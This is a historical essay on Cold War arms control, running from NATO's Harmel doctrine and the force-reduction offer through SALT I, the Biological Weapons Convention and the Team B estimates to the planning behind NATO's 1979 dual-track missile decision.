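The public saw only what the allies had agreed on. In June 1968, a British minister told Parliament that the working groups' reports were confidential and would not be published (Hansard, 1968). NATO also kept its new strategy of flexible response secret, adopted in the same month as the Harmel Report. Historians could follow the allies' quarrels more easily after 2004, when NATO put 250 records of the study online.

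### The troop offer and the invasion of Czechoslovakia

The report's first important result came in Reykjavik on 24 and 25 June 1968, when ministers from the countries in NATO's joint defense program, which no longer included France, called on the Soviet Union and its allies to prepare for talks on mutual force reductions. Their declaration, NATO's *Mutual And Balanced Force Reductions* (1968), required any cuts to be reciprocal and balanced in size and timing. NATO would not reduce its overall military capability except through such cuts.

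That last condition was a large part of the reason for the offer. *Current Problems in NATO*, a CIA memorandum of early 1969, reports that every NATO country in central Europe had reduced its forces between 1963 and 1968 (the figures exclude France), and that European defense spending fell sharply in 1968. The CIA's analysts thought that the allies had made the offer partly to head off further cuts by individual governments. The offer to negotiate helped protect NATO's forces from such cuts, because a finance minister who wanted to bring soldiers home could be told that doing so would give away something NATO might trade.

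On the night of 20 August, less than two months after the offer, the Soviet Union and four of its allies invaded Czechoslovakia to stop its communist government from liberalizing. This was the first serious test of the Harmel doctrine. NATO ministers met early, in November, and wrote of "grave uncertainty" about Soviet "calculations and intentions". They promised better forces and more money, and West Germany, Norway and the Netherlands offered to raise their planned spending. The ministers said that the prospects for troop reductions had suffered badly and that they had cut back contacts with the five invaders, but they kept détente as their goal and continued to prepare for talks.

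In practice, the allies soon resumed dealings with the East. In September several had endorsed a list of short-term trade sanctions, including a boycott of Eastern European trade fairs. Later that month, only Greece and the United States kept an agreement to avoid a fair in Plovdiv, Bulgaria, and most of the others sent official representatives. By early 1969, according to the CIA, only Greece and Turkey still wanted to prolong the "period of mourning". A declassified NATO report shows that in April the ministers told their council to list issues for possible negotiation with the East.

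Both tracks survived the invasion, but it changed what the allies expected from détente. They had hoped that contacts might lead to agreements on troops and even on Germany. Afterward, the CIA found, they saw détente more as a temporary accommodation to Europe as it was. Harmel drew a firmer lesson in a 1969 article, which Mattelaer quotes in the Egmont Institute volume, writing that any increase in pressure must always meet "an increase in defensive measures". His report had lacked such a rule for when to arm, though he still offered none for when to disarm.

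### Ostpolitik, Helsinki and Vienna

Willy Brandt, who had been Kiesinger's foreign minister, became West German chancellor in October 1969 and began his Ostpolitik, a policy of reconciliation with the East. In 1970 he signed treaties with the Soviet Union and Poland that accepted Europe's existing borders. The four powers that had occupied Berlin since the war agreed on access to the city in 1971, and Brandt's government signed a treaty with East Germany in 1972. Brandt used détente as a means, much as the majority in Harmel's working group had wanted. The report gave him an agreed allied policy to work within, which helped him answer the charge that he was drifting away from the West. But it probably did not cause Ostpolitik, since several West German officials had told their allies by early 1969 that they preferred to approach the East strictly one country at a time.

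The Warsaw Pact still wanted its European security conference. According to Davy, a historian of the negotiations, NATO's conditions included participation by the United States and Canada, a settlement of the dispute over Berlin, and the start of talks on troop reductions. The allies were now tying a step in détente to specific Soviet conduct, which the Harmel Report had not done. The conference opened in 1973, and 35 states signed the Helsinki Final Act in August 1975. It declared Europe's frontiers inviolable, which Soviet leaders had long wanted. It also committed the signatories to respect human rights, and dissidents in Eastern Europe later used that commitment against their governments.

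The troop talks made no progress. The allies repeated their invitation in NATO's *Declaration on Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions* (1970), but the Warsaw Pact did not answer directly. NATO was not ready either. Its political guidelines called for both sides to withdraw identical units, but NATO's *First Draft of the Working Group Report* (1970) found that the allies' own units differed from one another even when they had similar names, and that the Warsaw Pact's units differed substantially from NATO's. Another paper by the same NATO group admitted that the alliance had previously been unable to rely on its own figures for either side's strength.

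Negotiations opened in Vienna in October 1973 and ended in February 1989 without an agreement. The Warsaw Pact had more ground troops in central Europe, so equal cuts would have increased its proportional advantage, while cuts to an equal level would have required it to withdraw more troops. The two sides never agreed on how many soldiers the Warsaw Pact had there. The talks failed at their official purpose, but they gave NATO governments an answer to demands for unilateral withdrawals, including those of Senator Mansfield, who tried in 1971 to halve the American force in Europe. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had just signaled interest in troop talks, and Mansfield's opponents argued that it would be foolish to withdraw troops before negotiating. If the CIA was right about the motives behind the 1968 offer, some of the governments that had proposed the talks were not very disappointed when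 they dragged on.

### What held the two tracks together

Shea, a NATO official, calls the Harmel Report one of the alliance's "landmark achievements". NATO (2007) makes the doubtful claim that the report blunted pressures that might have dissolved the alliance. NATO's own history describes the fear of collapse as unjustified, and the CIA noted in early 1969 that France's withdrawal had not seriously tempted any other ally to follow. The invasion of Czechoslovakia may also have done more than the report to persuade governments that they still needed NATO. In November 1968, even the French foreign minister said the alliance should continue unless East–West relations changed radically.

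The evidence is better that the report gave governments a lasting way to pursue both defense and détente. Bozo credits it with strengthening the case for NATO's existence for at least two decades. The allies turned to it again in December 1983, after American missiles had begun to arrive in Europe and the Soviet Union had left the missile talks. Another Belgian foreign minister proposed a review of East–West relations, and in May 1984 NATO issued a statement reaffirming the "balanced approach" of 1967. It listed the Berlin agreement, better relations between the two German states, the SALT agreements and the Helsinki Final Act as results of the policy. NATO as an organization had negotiated none of these, though its members had consulted about them. In the same statement, NATO complained that the Soviet Union had carried out a "massive military build-up" and had not reciprocated the allies'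 restraint.

The statement also shows a weakness in the doctrine. Almost nothing the Soviet Union did could have counted against a policy that recommended both defense and détente, because the allies could cite agreements with Moscow as proof that détente worked and Soviet rearmament as proof that they needed defense. Rynning, who applies the Harmel doctrine to NATO's more recent disputes over Russia, calls it a framework that "falls short of providing structure and direction", a criticism that also fits the original text.

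But the lack of direction helped the allies agree. Unlike a single government, an alliance may hedge even when every member is sure about the rival, because the members have reached different conclusions. In 1967, a government that feared the Soviet Union could support détente in exchange for its neighbors keeping their armies strong, and a more hopeful one could support those armies in exchange for a common effort at détente. Neither had to persuade the other about Soviet intentions. A precise rule for when to stop arming or stop talking would have reopened that argument, and they might not have settled it by December.

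The disadvantage of such a bargain is that each track gains supporters who have reasons to continue it whether or not it works. It also leaves members without a common response when the rival does something shocking. In September 1968, NATO members all condemned the invasion of Czechoslovakia, and then each government decided for itself whether to attend the trade fair in Plovdiv.

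## SALT, the biological weapons ban and American estimates of Soviet intentions

While NATO waited for an answer to its offer of troop talks, the United States and the Soviet Union opened the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in November 1969 to negotiate about the nuclear weapons they aimed at each other. On 26 May 1972, President Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the two agreements that make up SALT I. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited missile defenses, and a five-year Interim Agreement limited offensive missiles. Both governments then kept building weapons that the agreements did not limit.

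### What SALT I limited and what it left free

An anti-ballistic missile shoots down incoming missiles. Many strategists feared that a country able to protect its cities would be freer to attack, and that its rival would build more missiles to overwhelm the defense. The ABM Treaty therefore let each country defend only two sites, its capital and one missile field. In 1974 the two governments cut this to one site with 100 launchers.

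The Interim Agreement froze launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) and submarine missiles at roughly their existing numbers. The Soviet Union kept about 1,600 ICBMs and the United States 1,054. American officials could accept the gap because the freeze did not cover bombers, where the United States was well ahead. *Easing The Tensions*, a history on the Atomic Archive website, points out that the freeze also did not address multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile send several warheads to separate targets.

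MIRVs made a first strike look more attractive. If two countries each have 1,000 single-warhead missiles, an attacker must use at least one missile for every missile it destroys. With three accurate warheads on each missile, the attacker could in theory destroy the other side's entire force with a third of its own. MIRVs were also hard to verify, because satellite images can be used to count silos but not the warheads on each missile.

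In *Preferred Limitations in SALT*, Spiers (1970) of the State Department advised that a MIRV ban and very low ABM levels would best serve American security. The Pentagon and the White House disagreed. The United States did propose a MIRV ban in April 1970, but it covered flight tests and required inspectors on Soviet territory. Only the United States had tested MIRVs by then. The Soviet delegation proposed instead to ban production and deployment but allow testing, which would have let the Soviet Union catch up and would have been nearly impossible to verify. Neither government tried hard to find a compromise, and the first American MIRVs entered service that summer.

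Kieninger argues in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* that Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger hoped MIRVs would restore American superiority and misjudged how fast the Soviet Union would follow. Raymond Garthoff, who served on the American SALT delegation and later reviewed the intelligence record for the CIA's *Watching the Bear*, puts the American lead at five years. Soviet missiles were larger, so they could eventually carry more warheads. William Hyland, who worked on Kissinger's staff, later called leaving MIRVs unrestricted "a truly fateful decision" that harmed American security. Kissinger wrote in 1983 that Moscow had ignored American hints about a ban, but Arms Control Wonk (2009) calls his account "a bit disingenuous". Soviet leaders might have refused any ban that preserved the American lead, but nobody found out because the United States never offered one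 without inspections.

### Bargaining chips

A bargaining chip is a weapons program that a government pursues at least partly to trade it away. The usual example of a successful one is Nixon's missile defense system, Safeguard (unrelated to the safeguards of 1963). Defense Secretary Melvin Laird proposed a dozen sites in March 1969. That August the Senate split 50–50 on the first phase, and the vice president broke the tie.

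According to *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018), Laird and his deputy, David Packard, believed that American electronics would eventually produce a far better defense than anything the Soviet Union could build, so Laird did not see Safeguard as a bargaining chip. When the fight in Congress convinced them that they would not get their twelve sites, they began to favor a strict treaty that would hold the Soviet Union to the low level Congress would pay for. Soviet negotiators accepted low limits in principle soon after the United States proposed them in April 1970. When the Senate seemed willing that summer to fund more sites, Laird and Packard regretted the offer, and in 1971 American negotiators asked for four sites to the Soviet Union's one. They pressed this demand for most of a year before settling for equality.

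Safeguard probably helped the American negotiators, who used it to insist on limiting defenses and offensive missiles together when the Soviets wanted to limit defenses first. But the Pentagon gave it up only because Congress had made it hard to keep. Maurer shows that even then, its supporters won the freedom to continue research and a clause allowing withdrawal, which they hoped to use once the technology and the politics had improved. The United States finished its only Safeguard site, in North Dakota, in 1975 and shut it within months.

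The military also wanted something in return for supporting SALT I. Laird told Congress that his support depended on money for a new missile submarine, the Trident, and a new bomber, the B-1. The Joint Chiefs asked for "assurances" about intelligence, modernization and research that closely resembled their conditions for the test ban. *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy* (Warnke, 2019) describes the modernization program as "the price for Senate approval". Senator Henry Jackson, who distrusted the agreements, persuaded Congress to demand that any later treaty give the United States equal numbers. Nixon let Jackson choose the Joint Chiefs' representative at the next round of talks, according to the Defense Department's official history.

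Laird's 1972 requests included a long-range cruise missile, a small pilotless jet that flies low to avoid radar. Neither the Navy nor the Air Force was enthusiastic, and in 1973 the Pentagon was ready to drop it. Kissinger asked officials to keep the program as a bargaining chip for SALT II. Over the next few years engineers made the missile accurate and fairly cheap, and the Pentagon came to want it. When Kissinger tried to trade limits on it in early 1976, defense officials objected, and President Ford, who faced a challenge from the right in his own party, dropped the deal. SALT II, which Carter and Brezhnev signed in June 1979, permitted cruise missiles on bombers and restricted the longer-range land and sea versions only until the end of 1981. Six months after the signing, NATO chose the land version as one of its two new missiles for Europe.

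Safeguard and the cruise missile fared differently as bargaining chips mainly because of how much support each had at home. Safeguard was expensive and unpopular, so Washington was willing to trade it. The cruise missile became harder to trade as it improved, although the improvement also gave Moscow more reason to want it stopped.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The United States had almost no arming track alongside the Biological Weapons Convention, which it signed with Britain and the Soviet Union in April 1972. Nixon had renounced biological weapons in November 1969 and ordered the military to destroy its stocks, without waiting for Moscow to do the same. His advisers thought that the weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal and that cheap means of mass killing would mostly help poorer countries. The convention bans making and keeping biological weapons but permits research for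 protection and other peaceful purposes, and it provides for no inspections. A government that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

Soviet leaders signed the convention and then secretly expanded their program. In the early 1970s they created Biopreparat, which passed as a civilian maker of vaccines and medicines and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The US government suspected the truth but could not prove it, and some eminent American scientists found the Soviet story plausible.

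The proof came largely from people who had worked in the program. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989, and Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, left for the United States in 1992. That year President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the program had existed. Researchers who mapped the Sverdlovsk victims found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. This evidence proves that the Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale, but its leaders' reasons are less clear. Alibek recalled that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. If their superiors thought the same, Nixon's restraint failed to reassure them because they had no way to check it.

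To hedge against Soviet cheating, the United States needed better detection, which the Chiefs had demanded in 1963, along with vaccines, drugs and doctors who could recognize an unnatural outbreak. Above all, it needed access to suspicious sites or informants inside them. It kept only a modest defensive research program. It did not need biological weapons of its own, because they could not have protected anyone from anthrax and nuclear weapons already gave Moscow a strong reason not to attack.

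Satellites could not fill that gap, because from above a plant that makes anthrax weapons can look much like one that makes vaccines. Eric Edelman, a former Pentagon official writing for CSBA, a Washington research institute, notes that the nuclear agreements of the 1970s relied on satellites and other remote monitoring because Moscow refused inspections. Such monitoring worked tolerably well for large objects. In 1983, for example, American satellites found a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk that broke the ABM Treaty, and the Soviet government eventually admitted the violation.

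### Wohlstetter and the "spiraling" arms race

In 1974 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter attacked the reasoning behind SALT in two articles in *Foreign Policy*. He compared American forecasts from 1962 to 1972 with actual Soviet deployments and found that the forecasts were usually too low. This contradicted a common view among supporters of arms control, that each side overestimated the other and then overreacted, in a spiral. American spending on strategic forces had meanwhile fallen, and Wohlstetter wrote that there could be no race "between parties moving in quite different directions".

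American intelligence agencies underestimated the Soviet missile buildup. In 1964, according to Garthoff, they expected the Soviet Union to have 400 to 700 ICBMs by mid-1970, but the actual number was 1,371. Even the Air Force, which usually gave the highest figures, had expected no more than 900. The analysts had assumed that Soviet leaders would stop once they had enough missiles to deter an attack, although the United States had not stopped there.

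The best-known reply came from Paul C. Warnke, a former defense official. His 1975 article "Apes on a Treadmill", which his grandson, also named Warnke, summarizes, did not contest the figures but argued that a numerical lead was worthless because neither country could use it. He proposed that the United States suspend several programs and continue its restraint if Moscow responded in kind.

Wohlstetter's figures also have limits. His period began just after American analysts had made their worst overestimate, the imaginary "missile gap" of 1959 to 1961. Counting launchers also leaves out the American buildup in warheads. Garthoff calculates that the United States added 1,060 missiles and bombers between 1963 and 1967, and that the Soviet Union added 1,050 in the next five years. By then the Americans had switched to adding warheads. In 1980 they still led by 9,200 warheads to 6,000.

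Soviet documents that became available decades later don't support either side of this debate very well. In *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, Podvig (2008) used the papers of Vitalii Kataev, an adviser to the Communist Party's secretary for defense industry. He concludes that the buildup of the 1970s came mainly from the inertia of the military industry, which no one in Moscow could restrain. For example, the Soviet Union chose three different MIRVed missiles largely to satisfy rival design bureaus and save money on silos. This supports Wohlstetter's doubt that Soviet programs were simply responses to American ones, but it doesn't support the fear many readers took from his articles, that the Soviet Union was seeking superiority. It also suggests that Warnke's experiment might have failed even if Soviet leaders had no wish to attack.

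### The Team B exercise of 1976

The low forecasts of the 1960s persuaded some of President Ford's outside advisers on intelligence that the CIA was still too complacent. In 1975 they proposed that a separate group study the same evidence. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, resisted, but his successor, George Bush, agreed. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) describes the exercise. "Team A" was the ordinary group of civilian and military analysts writing that year's estimate of Soviet strategic forces. Two of the three B Teams studied technical questions, and the third, which people usually mean by "Team B", studied Soviet objectives.

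Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the team, which had twelve weeks for its work. Its members and advisers included Daniel Graham, a retired general who had headed the Pentagon's intelligence agency; Paul Wolfowitz, then a young arms control official; Foy Kohler, who had led the Harmel study's group on defense; and Paul Nitze, who had represented the Pentagon at SALT. *Negotiating from Weakness, 1969–1975*, a chapter of a Nitze biography, says his aims there differed from Nixon's and Kissinger's. The team's report, the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), states openly that the organizers chose people known for a "more somber view" of the Soviet threat.

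Both teams could use the government's secret evidence, most of it from satellites and electronic eavesdropping. Team B argued that this evidence showed what the Soviet Union was building but not why, and that analysts filled the gap by assuming Soviet leaders thought like Americans, a mistake it called "mirror-imaging". Team B gave more weight to Soviet military writings and Russian history, and concluded from them that Soviet leaders believed they could fight and win a nuclear war, were seeking superiority, and might within ten years feel strong enough to challenge the West directly.

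Team A's estimate was more divided than its critics implied. Its main text said that the Soviet Union was striving for forces that would leave it better off than the United States after a nuclear war, but did not judge whether Soviet leaders thought they could achieve this. Military analysts believed that Soviet leaders did think so, and the State Department's analysts disagreed. A short estimate of January 1977, also titled *Soviet Strategic Objectives*, records the agencies' shared view that Soviet leaders wanted to increase their power steadily rather than settle for a lasting balance. The agencies also agreed that Soviet leaders had not accepted the American idea of mutual assured destruction, in which each side is safe because neither could survive a war.

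The Senate committee found that the choice of members had decided the result in advance. It also criticized the CIA for sending junior analysts to debate famous opponents. Senator Gary Hart called the exercise camouflage for political pressure. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan replied that a test of the official view needed people who disagreed with it. Senator Malcolm Wallop argued that nobody could judge the quality of the two estimates without asking which was correct, a question the committee had declined to consider.

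### Which claims later evidence bore out

Garthoff later checked Team B's criticisms of the official estimates and found that virtually all were wrong. He was not a neutral judge, having argued against such readings of Soviet aims in the 1970s, but many of the claims were specific enough to test:

| Subject | Team B in 1976 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Backfire bomber | Perhaps 500 built by early 1984 | 235 |
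| SS-16 mobile ICBM | The program would "continue apace" | The Soviet Union deployed none |
| Mobile missile defense | The Soviet Union would deploy it | It did not |
| Military spending | The civilian economy would not hold it back | Soviet leaders had just cut its rate and did not raise it for nine years |
| Civil defense | On course to keep losses in a nuclear war acceptable | Large but ineffective |

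The SS-16 forecast was more reasonable than the table suggests. Podvig found that Soviet planners in the mid-1970s intended to deploy about 260 of the missiles. They were dissatisfied with the SS-16 and gave it up in the SALT II negotiations.

Team B's reasoning about submarines had a deeper fault, because no discovery, or lack of one, could count against the threat. The team knew that Soviet scientists were spending heavily on ways to find submarines without using sound, but it had no evidence of a working system. It found this absence "difficult to understand" and suggested that the Soviet Union might already have deployed such a system.

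The claim that mattered most in American politics was that Soviet missiles would be accurate enough to hit American silos, creating a "window of vulnerability" in the early 1980s. American analysts estimated that the improved Soviet missiles of the late 1970s would land, on average, within 220 to 280 meters of their targets. Soviet planners' own figure, from flight tests, was 350 to 400 meters, according to Podvig. He calculates that Soviet forces in 1991 could barely match the ability to destroy silos that American intelligence had attributed to them a decade earlier. Podvig thinks Team B influenced the official estimates, while Garthoff attributes the error mainly to analysts' misreading of new Soviet tests.

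Intentions are harder to check. Both sides in the American debate knew that the Soviet Union was strengthening its silos and command posts. Team B took this as preparation to fight a nuclear war, but a country that expected to be attacked first would do the same. To help distinguish between these explanations, Podvig points to the guided warheads that Soviet engineers were developing. These would have been far more accurate, but the government left them out of the missiles it deployed in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Leaders planning a disarming strike would probably have wanted them.

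Strong Soviet silos had alarmed the Americans, and Soviet officers made a similar mistake about the United States. In interviews after the Cold War, published by the National Security Archive, they recalled noticing that American silos stood close together and had little protection. They concluded that the missiles must be meant for a first strike.

The interviews support Team B on one point. Team B had warned that Soviet forces would strike first if war seemed imminent, a possibility that American officials had come to play down, according to the History News Network's summary. The charge of mirror-imaging was also partly fair. Garthoff himself found it in the official estimates, where analysts who cared mostly about intercontinental weapons repeatedly failed to see why Moscow wanted so many aimed at Europe. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) still recommends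 Team B's critique for this reason. But an analyst who avoids mirror-imaging still has to work out what the rival thinks. A Soviet marshal could have talked about prevailing in a nuclear war without wanting one, just as an American official could. Pipes, in *Team B: The Reality Behind the Myth*, recalled with approval one such official's remark that anyone in his job who did not prepare to prevail in a nuclear war deserved impeachment.

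Team B also missed the most serious Soviet deception of the period. None of its ten papers on Soviet weapons programs dealt with biological weapons.

### Restraint or redirection

SALT restrained missile defense. In the late 1960s American analysts thought the Soviet Union might deploy as many as 7,000 defensive launchers, but the ABM Treaty limited it to 100. The forecast was probably inflated, but Laird and Packard's plans show that the United States, at least, would have built more if it could. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

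SALT mostly redirected the competition in offensive weapons from missiles to warheads. The number of Soviet ICBMs stayed near 1,400 from 1976 on, but by 1979 the MIRVed ones alone carried more than 3,000 warheads. Podvig doubts that the agreements did much even to hold the number of missiles steady, because Soviet plans had their own limits. Soviet planners wanted 6,200 to 6,500 ICBM warheads by the early 1980s and meant to stop there. American analysts, who wrongly assumed the buildup would continue, expected about 10,000 by 1988 if SALT II did not hold.

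Once SALT had fixed the number of launchers, the arms competition and American fears both shifted to warheads and accuracy, which were harder to observe and easier to exaggerate. The resulting alarm helped turn senators against SALT II, which never came to a vote. The agreements also covered only weapons that could reach one superpower's homeland from the other's, so the Soviet Union could deploy as many SS-20s as it liked.

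## What American and NATO papers show about the 1979 decision

West German officials worried about the SS-20 well before American officials did. Declassified American papers, along with British and West German records quoted by historians, show how this worry led over three years to a plan for 572 missiles and an offer of talks. The governments that agreed to the plan wanted quite different things from it.

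### Helmut Schmidt's speech and the neutron bomb

On 28 October 1977, Chancellor Schmidt told the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London that parity between the superpowers in intercontinental weapons made it more urgent to correct military imbalances within Europe. *Helmut Schmidt, Euromissiles, and the Peace Movement* (Cary, 2019) attributes the 1979 decision largely to this warning. *NATO's 1979 Dual-Track Decision* (Draber, 2014) likewise treats the decision as NATO's response to Schmidt's request, although Schmidt had asked for a balance and had not requested new American missiles.

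Others had complained before Schmidt. West German officials had been raising the subject in NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, a committee of defense ministers, since January 1976, according to Sonnenfeldt's *Memorandum From the Counselor (Sonnenfeldt) to Secretary of State Kissinger* (1976). Sonnenfeldt thought they were confused about their own interests. In Time's *NATO*, a magazine report of the period, British officials claimed that they had noticed the imbalance first and had written to Washington about it in early 1977. The planning group set up the High Level Group, which would design the missile force, about two weeks before Schmidt spoke. His speech mattered mainly because a West German chancellor had now publicly expressed doubts about the American guarantee.

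In private Schmidt was blunter. *The zero option and NATO's dual-track decision*, an article based on several countries' archives, quotes some of his conversations. In late 1978 he told Henry Kissinger that he doubted the United States would use its strategic nuclear forces in a crisis if the problem of the Soviet missiles remained unsolved. When he met the American, British and French leaders on Guadeloupe in January 1979, he said that a recent exercise scenario, with fighting in Germany alone, had appalled him, and that flexible response had a "missing link". That May he told Senator Joseph Biden that "in the end it will be necessary to acquire some hardware", though not enough for full parity. Carter came away from Guadeloupe with a different impression, noting that Schmidt was more inclined toward "appeasing the Soviets" than the other leaders were.

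American defense officials were slow to accept that NATO needed new longer-range weapons. In June 1977, Defense Secretary Harold Brown wondered whether strategic weapons and short-range battlefield weapons could together meet every need, so that NATO could let the weapons with ranges in between decline. By the spring of 1978, the High Level Group, under an American chairman, had agreed on an "evolutionary upward adjustment" in longer-range weapons, but the Carter administration did not endorse it. A British defense official complained that the Americans were playing down the case for these weapons in their account of the group's February meeting.

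A quarrel over the neutron bomb, a small nuclear warhead that killed mainly by radiation, made Washington more receptive. NATO might have used the bomb against Soviet tanks on West German soil. Carter wanted the allies to commit to accepting it before he ordered production. After months of protest in Europe they were close to doing so, but in April 1978 he postponed production. Vigil (2014), in *Elusive Equality*, calls this "bungling", which is the usual verdict. *The zero option and NATO's dual-track decision* gives Schmidt a larger part in the outcome. On its account, his government preferred longer-range missiles and worked to put off the neutron bomb indefinitely while appearing to agree to it in principle, and Carter took the blame for a result Schmidt wanted.

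Either way, the affair made the United States look unreliable. Burr lists it among the pressures that made the missile question hard for Carter to dismiss, along with Schmidt's speech and a campaign by the Committee on the Present Danger, a lobby of former officials that included Paul Nitze of Team B.

### The 1978 review and its four strategies

On 22 June 1978, Carter ordered a review of the whole subject, partly to prepare for consultations with the allies. His national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, issued the order as *Long-Range Theater Nuclear Capabilities and Arms Control* (1978). Officials called the review PRM-38, short for Presidential Review Memorandum 38.

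The military section, *Possible Long Range Theater Nuclear Modernization* (1978), compared eight possible forces, with weapons that included ground-, ship- and air-launched cruise missiles, ballistic missiles and more bombers. It started from the High Level Group's assumptions that NATO should add some long-range capability, but that an "excessive emphasis" on it might suggest that the alliance was building a separate European balance and no longer counted on American strategic forces. The section conceded that submarines were safer from attack than anything on land, but argued that the public could not see them and that firing one missile could give away a submarine's position and endanger the rest. Land-based missiles, it argued, would be "a direct and visible link" between an attack on NATO territory and danger to the Soviet homeland.

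The review weighed four strategies, and combining new missiles with arms control had the mildest drawbacks. Two senior State Department officials, Richard Ericson and George Vest, wrote of a "consensus" for this combination on 16 August, about a week before Carter's advisers met to discuss the review. Officials objected to the status quo over West German confidence, to missiles alone over relations with Moscow, and to arms control alone over NATO's leverage. None of these objections depended on whether the Soviet leaders were aggressive or afraid.

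Combining deployment with arms control talks also had problems. In instructions for a NATO meeting that November, the State Department warned that talks on these missiles might overburden SALT. According to an American paper of April 1979, allies with trouble at home might also make deployment "hostage to the outcome of arms control negotiations".

### What the allies wanted

West German and American officials discussed the problem in Washington in October 1978. An American suggested that the strategic situation had not fundamentally changed, only perceptions of it. Walter Stützle of the West German defense ministry replied that "reality was changed". Klaus Blech, who led the West German delegation, described a war in which both sides had begun using nuclear weapons in Europe. In that war, NATO would run out of suitable weapons first and have to decide whether to use American strategic forces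 well before Moscow faced a similar choice. Blech thought the danger would arise in the 1980s.

West Germany wanted missiles and arms control "meshed". It also would not accept new land-based nuclear weapons unless other NATO countries did too, because it feared "political and strategic isolation". It already had about half of NATO's theater nuclear weapons (those meant for use within a region such as Europe) on its soil. Its leaders also knew that a powerful Germany made its neighbors nervous. Blech joked that the country "had to be strong enough to beat Russians, but weaker than Luxembourg". Britain's acceptance alone would not be enough, because West Germany wanted at least one other host on the continent.

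British diplomats thought the West Germans had overreacted, but they supported new missiles to avoid a "problem of confidence" in the alliance. They worried more that arms control talks might give governments "an excuse not to go ahead" with deployment, so they wanted NATO to settle how many missiles it needed before exploring any limits. They also ruled out West German participation in any weapon that could reach the Soviet Union, which shows that Moscow was not their only concern.

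Norway's ambassador, Kjeld Vibe, had nearly the opposite worry. He cautioned in November 1978 that modernization should not hinder arms control, and he wanted NATO to depend less on nuclear weapons.

The Dutch government was under heavy pressure from antinuclear campaigners. On 6 November 1979, its representative asked that NATO's decision document include the possibility of an agreement so successful that the alliance could consider suspending its plans. He called this a "zero deployment" option, though a "theoretical" one. The others accepted the passage on condition that the document kept an "appropriate balance". On 28 November, another Dutch ambassador, Carl Barkman, went further and proposed that NATO agree to produce the missiles but decide on deployment only after seeing what the talks achieved. David Aaron, who represented the White House, answered that Congress would not pay for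 missiles without a place to deploy them.

Denmark's proposal for a six-month delay came up at the same meeting and failed. The British ambassador said delay would do military and political harm. Rolf Pauls of West Germany, whose government's doubts about the Americans had helped bring about the decision, warned that Americans might conclude that "Europeans were not interested in defending Europe".

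American officials wanted to show that they could lead. In their April 1979 paper, they wrote that the "greatest danger" of failure was that West Germany might start to doubt that it could rely on the United States and NATO. Someone also proposed that the CIA secretly spread propaganda about Soviet missiles to make deployment more popular. The agency's director, Stansfield Turner, and his senior colleagues rejected the idea.

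### The package of December 1979

NATO planned to station the missiles in five countries. West Germany would receive both types, according to the Congressional Research Service (1983), while Britain, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands would take only cruise missiles. Italy offered to host missiles late in the process, which helped meet West Germany's condition.

The 108 Pershing II launchers, in three battalions of 36, would replace older Pershings in West Germany. The 464 cruise missiles would be divided into 29 units called flights, each with four launchers carrying four missiles apiece. The US Government's *US Proposal for NATO Long-Range TNF Modernization* (1979), which the High Level Group considered in September, gives the reasons for having both types. The Pershing II could get through Soviet defenses and quickly hit "time-urgent" targets. Burr takes this to mean Soviet missile sites,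 and suspects that some NATO planners considered striking first. Cruise missiles were cheaper and easier to spread among several allies. Having both also protected NATO if one type failed or if Soviet engineers found a defense against it. The proposal puts the program's cost at about $4.9 billion in 1979 dollars, including ten years of operation.

In June 1979, American officials compared four possible forces in *Options for LRTNF Modernization* (LRTNF stands for long-range theater nuclear forces). The largest raised the familiar worry about decoupling, while critics might call the smaller ones a "token response". The largest also cost about half as much per warhead as the smallest, which consisted entirely of Pershings. The High Level Group had suggested a range, which the press reported as 200 to 600 warheads, and the United States proposed a force near the top of it.

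The September proposal gives several reasons for that size, without ranking them. The force had to be more than a gesture, and enough of it had to survive an attack to be usable. It also had to replace the old Pershings and provide missiles for several host countries, and larger units cost less to run per missile. The first two reasons were responses to the Soviet threat, while the others concerned replacement, alliance politics and overhead. No calculation in the declassified text leads to exactly 572. The force would still be far smaller than the Soviet one. American officials expected that by 1985 about 200 SS-20s would be aimed at Western Europe and Soviet long-range theater forces as a whole would be able to deliver at least 2,500 warheads. Even so, Barkman thought that 572 reflected "worst case" thinking.

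In the American planning papers, 1983 was the earliest date at which the missiles could be ready if NATO decided by the end of 1979, though short accounts often present it as a deadline that NATO set for Moscow. In *Modernization and Arms Control for Long Range Theater Nuclear Forces*, a mid-1979 set of prepared answers to likely questions, American officials pointed out that the delay would leave "ample opportunity" to see whether an agreement was possible. All the host countries were supposed to receive their first missiles at nearly the same time, to show that they shared the risk.

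NATO promised to withdraw 1,000 of the roughly 7,000 American nuclear warheads in Europe and to fit the 572 new ones within the lower total, so it would have to remove another 572 old warheads as the new ones arrived. The promise allowed governments to tell voters that NATO was not relying more on nuclear weapons. NATO gave up little, because the warheads it would withdraw were out of date and the Pentagon had wanted to be rid of them for years.

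In the 1979 decision, NATO proposed that the United States negotiate with the Soviet Union in SALT III, the expected next round of strategic talks, starting with land-based missiles. NATO required verification and equality "both in ceilings and in rights". If the ceiling were 300 warheads, for instance, the Soviet Union would have to scrap many of its missiles, while NATO could build up to 300 from nothing. Moscow was unlikely to see that as equal. Vigil argues that all the governments concerned claimed to want fair limits, but their conflicting ideas of nuclear equality prolonged the arms race in Europe and delayed a treaty.

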